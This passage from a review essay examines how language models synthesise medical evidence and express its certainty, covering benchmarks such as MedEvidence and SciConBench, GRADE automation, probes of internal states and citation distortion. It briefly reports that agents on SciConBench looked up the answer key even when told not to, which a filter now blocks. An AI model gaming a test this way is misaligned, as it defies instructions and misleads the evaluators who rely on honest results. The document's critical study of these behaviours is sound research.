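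Choosing between these results requires knowing why the small trials differ from the large one. If the staff who diagnosed heart attacks in the small trials knew who was taking the drug, the best estimate is probably close to the large trial's 1.00. If the small trials enrolled sicker patients, whom the drug does help, then 0.61 and 1.00 may both be right for different people, and neither average applies to either group. It is also possible that small trials that found no effect went unpublished. Adding three such trials of the same size would move the random-effects result from 0.73 to 0.85 and leave the fixed-effect result at 0.95. The four published results are the same in all these cases, so someone has to appraise the trials, and an LLM that has only run the formula correctly has not done that.

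### The MedEvidence test

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can weigh studies already found for them. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. The model gets the studies the reviewers used, in full if they are free to reuse and otherwise as abstracts. It picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

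The correct answer is whatever the reviewers concluded. "Uncertain effect" means they analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means they had too little data to analyse.

Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 came second with 60.4%. Models that reason at length before answering were not consistently better than those that don't, and extra training on medical texts mostly made models worse. Three patterns concern weak evidence:

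- DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did.
- Accuracy rose with the certainty that the reviewers had assigned to the evidence.
- Every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect".

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings.

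A year later, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the paper, with a 25th model and two examples of the problem. One question was whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers had answered "uncertain effect" because there were very few cases, the diagnosis is rather subjective, and the people making it in one study knew which patients had started early.

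The other example shows that counting can also hide a real effect. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, and the model's output was "no difference". But the pooled result favoured continuous compressions, with a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the three trials had been equally large and had all found a risk ratio of 1.21, each one's interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.66. That range includes 1, which means no difference, so each trial would have been inconclusive on its own.

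### Do models lack scepticism?

Some of the transcripts support the charge. In one small trial, a stimulant significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, while the placebo group's improvement was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that fatigue was lower with the drug. The reviewers had compared the two groups directly and found no difference, an answer no model gave. An improvement of 6 points can be significant and one of 5 points not, even when the 1-point difference between them is not significant. In another case, DeepSeek V3 had the full text of a school trial of daily Covid tests as an alternative to isolation. It answered "no difference" without mentioning that much of the staff's test data was missing, which was one of the reviewers' two reasons for calling the effect uncertain.

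But the contrast with human experts is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers' conclusions are the answer key, so they score 100% by definition. A fairer comparison is with the three clinicians Polzak and colleagues recruited to read the same pages as the models. The clinicians scored between 65% and 75% on 20 questions, taking about ten minutes per question. The best clinician got 15 right, and a model would get 12 or 13 at DeepSeek V3's overall rate. With so few questions, that gap could easily be luck. We also don't know how often the clinicians recognized an uncertain effect, because there is no separate score for those questions.

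Low-certainty questions are harder for anyone, and a second team of reviewers might well have chosen a different category. Strong evidence tends to come from large trials that agree, so almost any reading of the abstracts gives the right answer. The models that did reasonably well overall often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference", a distinction that depends partly on the reviewers' wording. If a review reported "no significant difference", the people who built the benchmark recorded "no difference", even though a small trial can fail to find a significant difference when there is a large one.

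The models sometimes erred on the side of caution. Three trials had tested a device that closes a hole in the heart to prevent strokes. None found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but one did when it counted patients by the treatment they actually received. DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain, and the benchmark marked this wrong because the reviewers had concluded that there was no difference. Polzak and colleagues think the model was overthinking, and they may be right.

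The gap between 92% and 41% should also be read with caution, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed with the review. They had the model answer the question from that study alone and checked whether its answer matched the review's. For a question with only one study, this is almost the same as the test itself. If the model answers wrongly, the study is labelled as disagreeing, and the wrong answer then counts as a failure on a question with disagreeing studies. When two clinicians repeated the labelling on a sample, they agreed with the model's labels 74% of the time.

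Yet 41% is higher than vote counting would predict, since a model that only counted votes would score close to zero on questions where no single study gives the right answer. Either many of the labels are wrong, or DeepSeek V3 sometimes combined the studies as a reviewer would and reached answers that none of them gave alone.

Only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full, but the missing text explains only part of the models' difficulty. The researchers checked that the studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in each analysis reported usable numbers. Those numbers are enough to work out the direction of an effect, but often not to find the flaws that made the reviewers doubt it. But when the researchers compared full texts with abstracts alone, the best models usually gained only a little from the full texts (4.8 percentage points for DeepSeek R1), and most of the weakest models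 did worse with them. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study, where there was nothing to combine. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in judging individual studies, as in the previous section.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to summarize each study, note its design and population, and grade it on a scale from systematic reviews down to expert opinion. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%. This was not a very good test of whether instructions can make a model sceptical. The scale mostly ranks study designs, and Cochrane reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomized trials, so most of the studies would have received similar grades. The prompt also gave no detailed guidance on dropouts or blinding, and the models had to answer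 from their own summaries, which may have left out numbers they needed.

So the test supports the claim that the models of early 2025 seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often overlooked flaws that mattered to the reviewers, which is narrower than the claim about scepticism. It doesn't establish that a busy clinician with the same pages would do much better.

MedEvidence can also detect only one kind of flattening. The researchers recorded both "the drug reduces falls" and "the drug may reduce falls" as "lower", so a model that treats the two findings as equally strong still gets full marks. Later tests address the separate question of whether a model can name the grade of a finding.

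### GPT-5 without the studies

Many people ask a chatbot a medical question without giving it any studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini this way on about 8,500 questions, each based on the abstract of a Cochrane review. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence". GPT-5 was right 67.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. Since "yes" was correct for 60.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini did no better than a program that always answers "yes".

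GPT-5 gave the right answer to 76% of the "yes" questions, 65% of the "no" questions and only 37% of the "no evidence" questions. Wang and Chen's figures suggest that it answered "no evidence" too often, and often to the wrong questions. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right, which implies that it gave about 1,300 of them, although that answer was correct for only 1,054 questions. Wang and Chen instead take the results to mean that the model gives confident answers and under-reports uncertainty.

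By the measure from the first section, that is misranking rather than inflation. GPT-5 answered "no evidence" to 37% of the questions where that was right and to about 12% of the others. The slope is therefore 0.25, which means its answers preserved only about a quarter of the difference between questions with and without an answer.

GPT-5 also rarely detected conflict between types of study. When asked whether a review had found a discrepancy between randomized trials and observational studies, it was right 59.1% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting real discrepancies was only 0.13. A reader who relies on such answers will seldom learn that cohort studies favoured a treatment when the trials did not.

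Accuracy was higher for well-known reviews here too, with GPT-5 answering 59% of questions correctly when the review had fewer than 10 citations and 79% when it had more than 100. The model was presumably recalling conclusions from its training data, which is easier for well-known reviews. A little-known review can be just as rigorous as a famous one, so this adds errors unrelated to the strength of the evidence.

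Wang and Chen then retested GPT-5 on questions it had got wrong, this time giving it abstracts to read. With the abstract of the right review, it answered 79% correctly. With up to three related abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, it answered 23% correctly, and with a random abstract, 10%. The model could usually repeat a conclusion that experts had already reached, but it usually failed to reach the same conclusion from related abstracts. The search for those abstracts may have missed the important trials, so the result depends on finding studies as well as combining them.

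Results were more encouraging for guidelines, at least with GPT-4o-mini. Asked whether recommendations from the American Heart Association had evidence behind them, it matched the expected answer 94.0% of the time. Of its roughly 155 errors, 115 concerned the weakest positive recommendations. Most official recommendations presumably have some evidence behind them, so a model could do well by nearly always answering "yes". On questions from guidelines written as ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 56.3%, and it was right only 31.6% of the time when the correct answer was "no".

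### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published MedEvidence scores for models released in 2026. The closest substitute is SciConBench, a harder benchmark from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). It also uses Cochrane reviews, but the AI must search the web for the evidence and write a full conclusion. A filter blocks Cochrane's own pages and anything published after the review, because agents otherwise look up the answer, sometimes even when told not to.

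Another model splits each AI conclusion into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of the AI's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it does not contradict. If the review supports six of an answer's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the AI included, and F1 combines precision and recall.

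In the first round, on 268 recent reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best, with an F1 of 0.337. Between 45% and 84% of the systems' conclusions in that round contradicted the review at least once, depending on the system and the settings. The SciConBench website now tests new models from seven labs every month. GPT-6.1 Sol has since reached an F1 of 0.411, and no model has exceeded 0.49 on any of the three measures with the filter on.

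These scores understate how well the models perform. A true statement lowers precision if it isn't in the review. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95. A second team of experts working from scratch would surely score lower, but Jung and colleagues did not test one. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on 69% of them.

The logs are more informative than the scores. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of how agents had reached their conclusions. Agents failed at synthesis in 18 of them and at search or source selection in 6. They presented "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was, or gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. The low number of search failures is surprising, given how many eligible studies agents miss. Perhaps a missing trial often leaves the conclusion unchanged, or perhaps a misused source is easier to spot in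 a log than a missing one.

Being able to read an existing review helps an AI tool, but less than it should. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, could read the Cochrane reviews during its test, and it scored 0.522. Even so, 50.8% of its conclusions contradicted the review at some point. The figure was 56.3% for Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave models the right studies for 81 published meta-analyses, so the models didn't have to find them. The best model's conclusions scored 3.17 out of 5, as rated by another model whose ratings correlated well with those of medical experts (0.81). When the evidence contained factual errors, none of the models rejected it, and they wrote coherent but false conclusions. Human reviewers might also miss some of these errors, because a false result can look just like a true one. But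 when one study contradicts all the others, a reviewer has a reason to look at it again.

### Agreement that the articles do not support

Outside medicine, researchers often can't pool results because studies disagree about definitions or mechanisms rather than the size of an effect. In the Spanish plume articles, for example, authors disagree about where the air comes from and even what the name means.

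Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to three tools in the summer of 2026 and asked each for a critical synthesis on ten themes. The tools were Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM with Gemini 3.5. Two experts, one of whom had led the published human review of the same articles, rated the results without knowing which tool had written them. The tools' average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 out of 5, and each tool scored lower for insight.

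On the theme of what the literature agrees on, all three tools overstated the agreement, although the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". The prompt also included a warning against turning repeated but unsupported claims into facts, but one synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do. The 1968 paper that first described the phenomenon defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis repeated the common mistake instead of the original definition, much as three weak trials can outweigh a strong one when studies are combined.

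The tools also differed in how selectively they cited. Of the articles Codex cited, 48% were among the 18 that discuss the plume in depth. For Claude, the share was only 23%, not much more than the 18% expected from random selection. But a tool can cite an article without giving it much weight, and one of the two experts liked Claude's synthesis best, while the other rated all three about equally. Each tool wrote only one synthesis, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

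The overstated agreement is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in all three syntheses. A lack of instructions doesn't explain it, since the prompt also required each tool to end with a list of the sources for and against every claim.

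## How AI states the certainty of evidence

In the MedEvidence test, every model did poorly when the reviewers' answer was "uncertain effect". A model can fail there because it doesn't detect that the evidence is weak, or because it detects the weakness but leaves it out of the answer. Fixing the first problem requires making the model better at appraising studies, while a better prompt or some extra training may be enough to fix the second.

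A model might also grade the certainty of the evidence for a claim correctly when asked, but never mention it otherwise. Someone who asks a chatbot whether warm footbaths help with sleep probably won't also ask how certain the evidence is, so most users will learn this only if the answer includes it.

### Reading the grade from a model's internal state

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether models represent the strength of evidence internally and whether they state it when asked. The experiments ran in June 2026 on 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models included versions of Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

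As a model reads a claim, it converts the text into a long list of numbers, its internal state. A linear readout is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each grade has its own set of weights, and the formula predicts the grade with the highest total. If the state were just the numbers 3 and 1, and the weights for "low" were 2 and −1, the total for "low" would be 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Tayebi Arasteh found the weights from 14,425 clinical claims with known grades, then tested the formula on 3,093 others. If the formula works on claims that weren't used to find the weights, the internal state must contain information that correlates with the grade.

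Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to grade the same claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six of the 22 models gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the format, so the results for stated grades cover only the other 16.

| Method | Correct grades (median for models) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Grade stated by the model | 22.2% |
| Linear readout | 47.0% |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% |

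Showing the models eight graded examples first didn't help (21.8%). The last row is included because almost half of the test claims were graded "low". A program that always gave that answer would have beaten the readout, but it would have been disqualified under the study's rules for giving only one grade.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here. Rank correlation with the correct grades is a better one, because it measures how well the claims were ordered, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 meaning perfect order. The readout ordered the claims somewhat correctly, with a correlation of 0.34, while the correlation for the stated grades was −0.03. So the models' internal states contained information related to the grades, but practically none of it reached their answers.

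That information was mostly vocabulary. A simple program that counts words and letter sequences, with no language model, recovered the grades better than the readout did. It scored 78.9, compared with a median of 71.8 for the readout, on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Tayebi Arasteh also fitted the readout's weights on two grading systems and tested them on a third, where the readout's score fell to 52.0. The readout had apparently learned which words go with which grades in a particular collection, and those associations did not carry over to the third system.

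Surprisingly, the smallest model gave the best readout. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to the surface of the text. Another possible explanation is overfitting, because larger models generally have more numbers in their internal states, which makes it easier for the formula to fit chance patterns in the training claims. When Tayebi Arasteh combined the word-counting score with the internal state, the result was 5.6 points worse than the word-counting score alone. Overfitting would also explain this, since a well-fitted formula could ignore numbers that don't help. If overfitting is the cause, a better readout might find more than vocabulary.

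### What counted as the correct grade

The 20,611 graded claims came from four sources:

| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials | 19,870 | How a computer's estimate of the trial's risk of bias ranks within the database |
| Medical practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | Apparent strength of the evidence before that trial |
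| US Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | The panel's finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The panel's letter grade |

Expert panels graded fewer than 2% of the claims. For the 96% that came from Trialstreamer, the quarter of trials with the best risk-of-bias estimates counted as moderate certainty, the middle half as low and the bottom quarter as very low. None could count as high, although randomized evidence starts at high under GRADE, so a model that followed GRADE's normal rules would often have been marked wrong. Models were also given only a short statement of each trial's findings, typically about 22 words, which reveals little about how the trial's methods compare with those of 20,000 others.

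The grading of overturned practices is even odder. One claim reports that lockable pesticide boxes did not reduce self-poisoning in a trial in rural Sri Lanka, and it ends by calling the result a reversal. The correct grade for this claim was "high" because the grade reflected how strong the case for the boxes had seemed before the trial.

The readout learned these conventions from 14,425 examples, while the models had at most eight, so much of the gap between them may reflect practice with an unusual grading scheme. The result is good evidence that the grades these models give to bare claims are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that the models judge the evidence soundly and fail to report that judgement.

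Tayebi Arasteh also tried to use the signal. Pushing six models' internal states toward a higher grade changed the certainty they expressed no more than pushing in a random direction did. A readout meant to flag claims with low or very low grades was right 70.6% of the time. Flagging every claim would have been right slightly more often, because 73% of the test claims had those grades. The readout did rank claims better than chance, which could help a reviewer who has time to check only some of them, but a word-counting program would do about as well.

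None of this was tested on the models most people use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders inspect the internal states of their largest models, and those models also retain far more of the medical literature than the models tested.

### Can anyone grade a bare claim?

GRADE raters would refuse to grade a claim without its studies, and would also want to know exactly what it means. Since 2017, as Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues recall in *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, GRADE has defined certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. "The tablet prevents falls" doesn't name a threshold. In the invented falls example, the same six trials gave moderate certainty that the tablet prevents any falls, but low certainty that it prevents a worthwhile number.

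A model could still know the answer if its training data included the relevant review. Wang and Chen tested this recall alongside the yes-or-no questions described earlier. They asked for the quality of the evidence behind each Cochrane question, and the five possible answers were the four GRADE levels and "missing". GPT-5 was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%. Random guessing would score 20%, and always choosing the most common answer would score higher.

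These scores are low, but part of the task was impossible, because nobody can tell from a question that a review's abstract doesn't mention certainty. Reviews also rate each outcome separately, so a single label for a whole review often simplifies its findings. GPT-4o had extracted the labels from the abstracts, which probably added some mistakes.

The models' grades were more informative for heart guidelines. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o-mini score the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. The average score was about 4.1 or 4.2 for recommendations with the best evidence (several randomized trials or a meta-analysis), about 3.9 for those based on a single trial or non-randomized studies, and 3.6 to 3.8 for those based on limited data or expert opinion. Wang and Chen take this as a sign that the model's scores mirror the clinical hierarchy of evidence.

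The scores rank the evidence in the right order, but the differences are tiny. If the best evidence deserves a 5 and expert opinion a 1, the slope is only about 0.1, so the scores are severely compressed. A reader who saw a 3.7 for expert opinion would think the evidence was fairly good.

The wording of the recommendations may also have helped the model, since phrases such as "is reasonable" suggest how strongly the panel supports each one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) raises the same problem for research articles. The open model GPT-OSS 120B rated claims as strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. It may have been responding to hedges in the text or only to the topic. A model that grades by topic would give the same score to a good and a bad trial of the same drug.

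### Grading a full set of studies

A more realistic task is to grade evidence that reviewers have already collected. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) introduced URSE, a program that applies an adapted version of GRADE to meta-analyses of randomized trials. On 115 Cochrane reviews, it gave the same certainty rating as the human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

URSE did much better on most of the separate judgements that go into a rating than on the final rating. It was right 97% of the time on whether there were enough participants, 98% on the quality of the review's methods, and 90% on heterogeneity, meaning how far the trials' results differ beyond what chance would cause. On risk of bias it was right only 73% of the time. If errors on the four judgements were independent and any one of them made the final rating wrong, URSE would be right 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90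 × 0.73 = 62% of the time, almost exactly what it achieved, and most of the errors would come from risk of bias.

These four measures also leave out two of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating, indirectness and publication bias. One of the measures, the quality of the review's methods, concerns how well the reviewers worked, but a careful review can find very poor evidence. URSE's developers argue against fully automating the rating because GRADE depends on judgement and context, and they suggest combining the program with human evaluation.

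A set of fixed rules has come much closer to human ratings. In *Paper 1*, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) wrote decision rules for risk of bias, indirectness and inconsistency. A program applied the rules to two network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, and suggested a rating for each of 374 pairs of treatments that trials had compared directly. Two raters then looked at the data and the suggestion, and confirmed or changed the rating. For the 292 pairs with only one study, the program and the raters agreed every time. For the other 82, they agreed on 96% of the overall ratings and at least 99% of the judgements in each of the three areas.

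### Why fixed rules agree so well with people

The agreement is high partly because people had already done the hardest work. The program started from ratings of each study's risk of bias and indirectness, and two reviewers had made the indirectness ratings by hand. Most of the remaining work is arithmetic. For the 78% of pairs with only one study, there could be no inconsistency between studies, so the program had only to carry over the ratings it started with.

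The raters also saw the suggested rating before they gave their own. People tend to accept reasonable suggestions, particularly after seeing hundreds of them, so some of the agreement may have come from raters following the program. Having them grade the evidence first would show how much. URSE was tested in a way closer to this, because the Cochrane ratings already existed, so its 63% and the 96% of Kamso and colleagues don't measure the same thing.

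Still, rules help keep strong and weak findings apart. The same inputs always produce the same rating, whereas the language models in the risk-of-bias tests often changed their ratings on a second run. A reader can also see which rule lowered a rating and object to it. But the rules pass on any error in their inputs. If the risk-of-bias ratings had come from ChatGPT-o3, whose earlier ratings were only weakly related to expert judgement, the program would have produced reproducible GRADE ratings that were often wrong.

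In the falls trials, a program can check whether the whole range of plausible effects lies above a threshold, but a person has to set that threshold by deciding how many prevented falls would justify a daily tablet. Older people who already take eight tablets may decide differently from those who take none.

Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists other choices that reviewers must still make or check when AI helps with the rating. They include:

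- the exact question, and the source for the risk that patients face without treatment
- the threshold for each outcome, and whether an estimate is close enough to zero to count as "little or no effect"
- fixed-effect or random-effects pooling, which gave very different results in the heart attack example
- how much of the weight must come from studies at high risk of bias before the rating drops
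- which subgroups to examine, and which of them should benefit more

Guyatt's group is building its own AI tool for Core GRADE, and Guyatt wants it to justify every key decision so that people can check it. He expects the tool to speed up the work greatly, but only for users who understand GRADE well. That is a serious limitation, since people with little training in GRADE have the most to gain from a tool that applies it for them.

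The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system, is developing an official tool called GRADErater. In *AI-enabled GRADE*, Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles for the tool: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. The team took the decision rules from official GRADE publications and had GRADE experts validate them. The rules cover every part of the certainty rating for both ordinary and network meta-analyses.

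A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface before asking the Working Group for formal approval. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues report no accuracy results yet. The official tool will start as a set of rules, and they plan to add generative AI later. This order seems sensible because it lets users compare any later AI judgement with a rating whose reasons they can follow.

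*Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a review of studies published up to February 2025, found twelve such tools, half of which were still experimental and needed human oversight. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for developing clinical guidelines, directs human oversight by sending experts the cases on which AI raters disagree.

### Certainty in ordinary answers

Cochrane writers have to mention the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane's plain-language summaries use standard sentences to do this, according to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*. If high-certainty evidence shows a large effect, the summary states without qualification that the treatment causes a large reduction or increase. If the certainty is very low, the recommended sentence says it is unclear whether the treatment has an effect.

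Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots do something similar in everyday answers, or whether they do it more for weak findings than for strong ones. The available studies are less direct, but most suggest that chatbots mention certainty too rarely. In a 2026 test reported by Medical Brief, Tiller and colleagues collected 250 chatbot answers on health topics, including alternatives to chemotherapy and the best supplements for overall health. The answers consistently sounded confident and contained few caveats. The team designed the questions to draw out bad advice, so ordinary questions may get better answers.

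Studies of particular specialties report similar problems. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a 2026 systematic review, found that openly dangerous advice was uncommon, but several of the studies it covers raised concerns about missing warnings, overgeneralization and confident wording without clinical qualifications. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, also published in 2026, reported that chatbots answering questions about vegetarian and vegan diets often didn't show what evidence their specific claims were based on.

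A capable model may omit doubts that it can express when asked. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6-Astra could identify unstudied research questions, but its ordinary answers seldom made clear that they were unstudied. The test covered gaps in the literature, not GRADE ratings. It is still better evidence than the readout of internal states that a model's prose can differ from its judgement, because the model gave the correct judgement in words.

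Training is one likely cause. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites two studies from 2025. Ulmer and colleagues found that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and therefore hedge little. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If health chatbots behave this way too, frightened patients may hear the least about how uncertain the evidence is.

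Different training can change this. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained a medical model by scoring its answers against a list of criteria for each question. In one example, a user wanted a definitive statement on saffron tea for mild depression. Before the training, the model described the tea as comparable to antidepressants. Afterwards, it discussed the trial evidence, made clear that the effect was uncertain and explained that the tea alone was not enough as a treatment. The developers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it shows that such training can work but not how often it does.

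Adding more caveats would not be enough. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives the lowest score, 1, to an answer with false certainty and only a 2 to one with a generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor". An answer gets a 4 if its confidence is in proportion to the evidence and it separates what is established from what is uncertain or missing. The low score for generic hedges seems right, because if every answer ends with the same advice to see a doctor, readers can't use it to tell which answers rest on good trials.

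### How readers respond

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) cites two trials in which people tended to assume that evidence was of high quality unless told otherwise. Being told that the quality was low reduced their trust in the information, their belief that the measure worked and their willingness to adopt it. A chatbot that never mentions certainty will therefore make weak findings look like strong ones, even if it exaggerates nothing.

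Holst and colleagues ran two trials of their own, in the United States and Norway, in spring 2023. Participants read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses protects against Covid. The summaries either described the uncertainty in plain language, described it in GRADE's standard terms, or didn't mention it. The following shares of readers correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was:

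| Wording | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE terms | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Plain language also helped people recognize that there wasn't enough evidence to be sure (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE terms was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). Even with plain language, most of the American readers got it wrong. So a chatbot that accurately labeled each claim "low certainty" would still leave many readers confused. It would probably do better to explain the doubt in everyday words.

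All the participants read about the same uncertain finding, so a wording that made people doubt everything would also have scored well. These trials therefore can't show which wording best helps readers tell strong findings from weak ones.

AI can help people write plain language summaries that readers understand about as well as those written without it, if someone checks them. Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, randomly assigned 465 adults to read three summaries that people had written with ChatGPT or three that Cochrane had published for the same reviews. Average comprehension was 88.9% with the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% with the others, and readers trusted both about equally. People had checked the AI-assisted summaries and corrected numerical errors before the trial, so the result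 doesn't apply to unedited ChatGPT summaries. The comprehension score also covered the whole summary, so readers could have scored well without understanding the certainty ratings.

Hedges in chatbot answers affect how much people trust them, though the effect depends on the wording. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Impersonal expressions of uncertainty had a weaker effect.

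Phrases such as "I'm not sure" describe a model's confidence in its own answer, not the certainty of the evidence. A model can have high confidence that the evidence on footbaths is poor, or low confidence about what a large, excellent trial found. A reader who sees "I'm not sure" can't tell whether better evidence exists.

More detail about a model's confidence doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the doubtful words shaded in red. A fourth group saw none of these.

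Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. The scores were unreliable because models often give wrong answers high confidence scores. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept this flaw to make the test realistic. None of the displays reliably helped people answer correctly.

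## How caveats are lost when findings are cited

A reader who gets a well-worded caveat may not pass it on. Most people learn about a study secondhand, from a review, the introduction to another paper or now an AI report, and each writer decides what to keep. Findings lost their caveats this way long before language models existed.

### A claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced through the medical literature the claim that muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, and that it injures them, in a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis. Beta-amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim and 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

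Ten of the papers contained experimental data for or against the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments.

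Greenberg calls this citation bias, where researchers systematically ignore papers that conflict with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain it, because two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones.

The second distortion is amplification, in which a claim gains support through citations to papers that have no data on it, such as reviews. Greenberg measured it by counting citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 paths from the papers to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths.

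The third is invention, which covers several ways of creating a fact by citation. One experimental paper suggested that beta-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Authors also cited papers as support for the opposite of what those papers showed. In one experiment, the muscle fibres of three of five patients contained none of the protein that beta-amyloid is made from, and the other two patients had it in only a few fibres. Three later papers cited this as support for the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.

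Greenberg also simulated a literature in which everyone who made the claim cited the critical evidence too. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the most authoritative, by a measure like the ones search engines use to rank web pages. He did not test whether the claim is true, and he chose it for its importance to patients, not at random. His study is therefore good evidence of how citation can turn a weak finding into an accepted one, but not of how often this happens.

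### How often papers misquote their sources

The best estimate of the error rate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies that had compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources. A quotation here is any statement with a reference attached, not only a verbatim one. The review found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, which usually means that the source did not support the statement at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s.

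The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some studies also counted it as an error when an author cited a review for a result from someone else's experiment, the habit behind amplification. Baethge and Jergas did not sort the errors by direction, so nobody can tell from their figures how many made a finding sound stronger.

### The arithmetic of repetition

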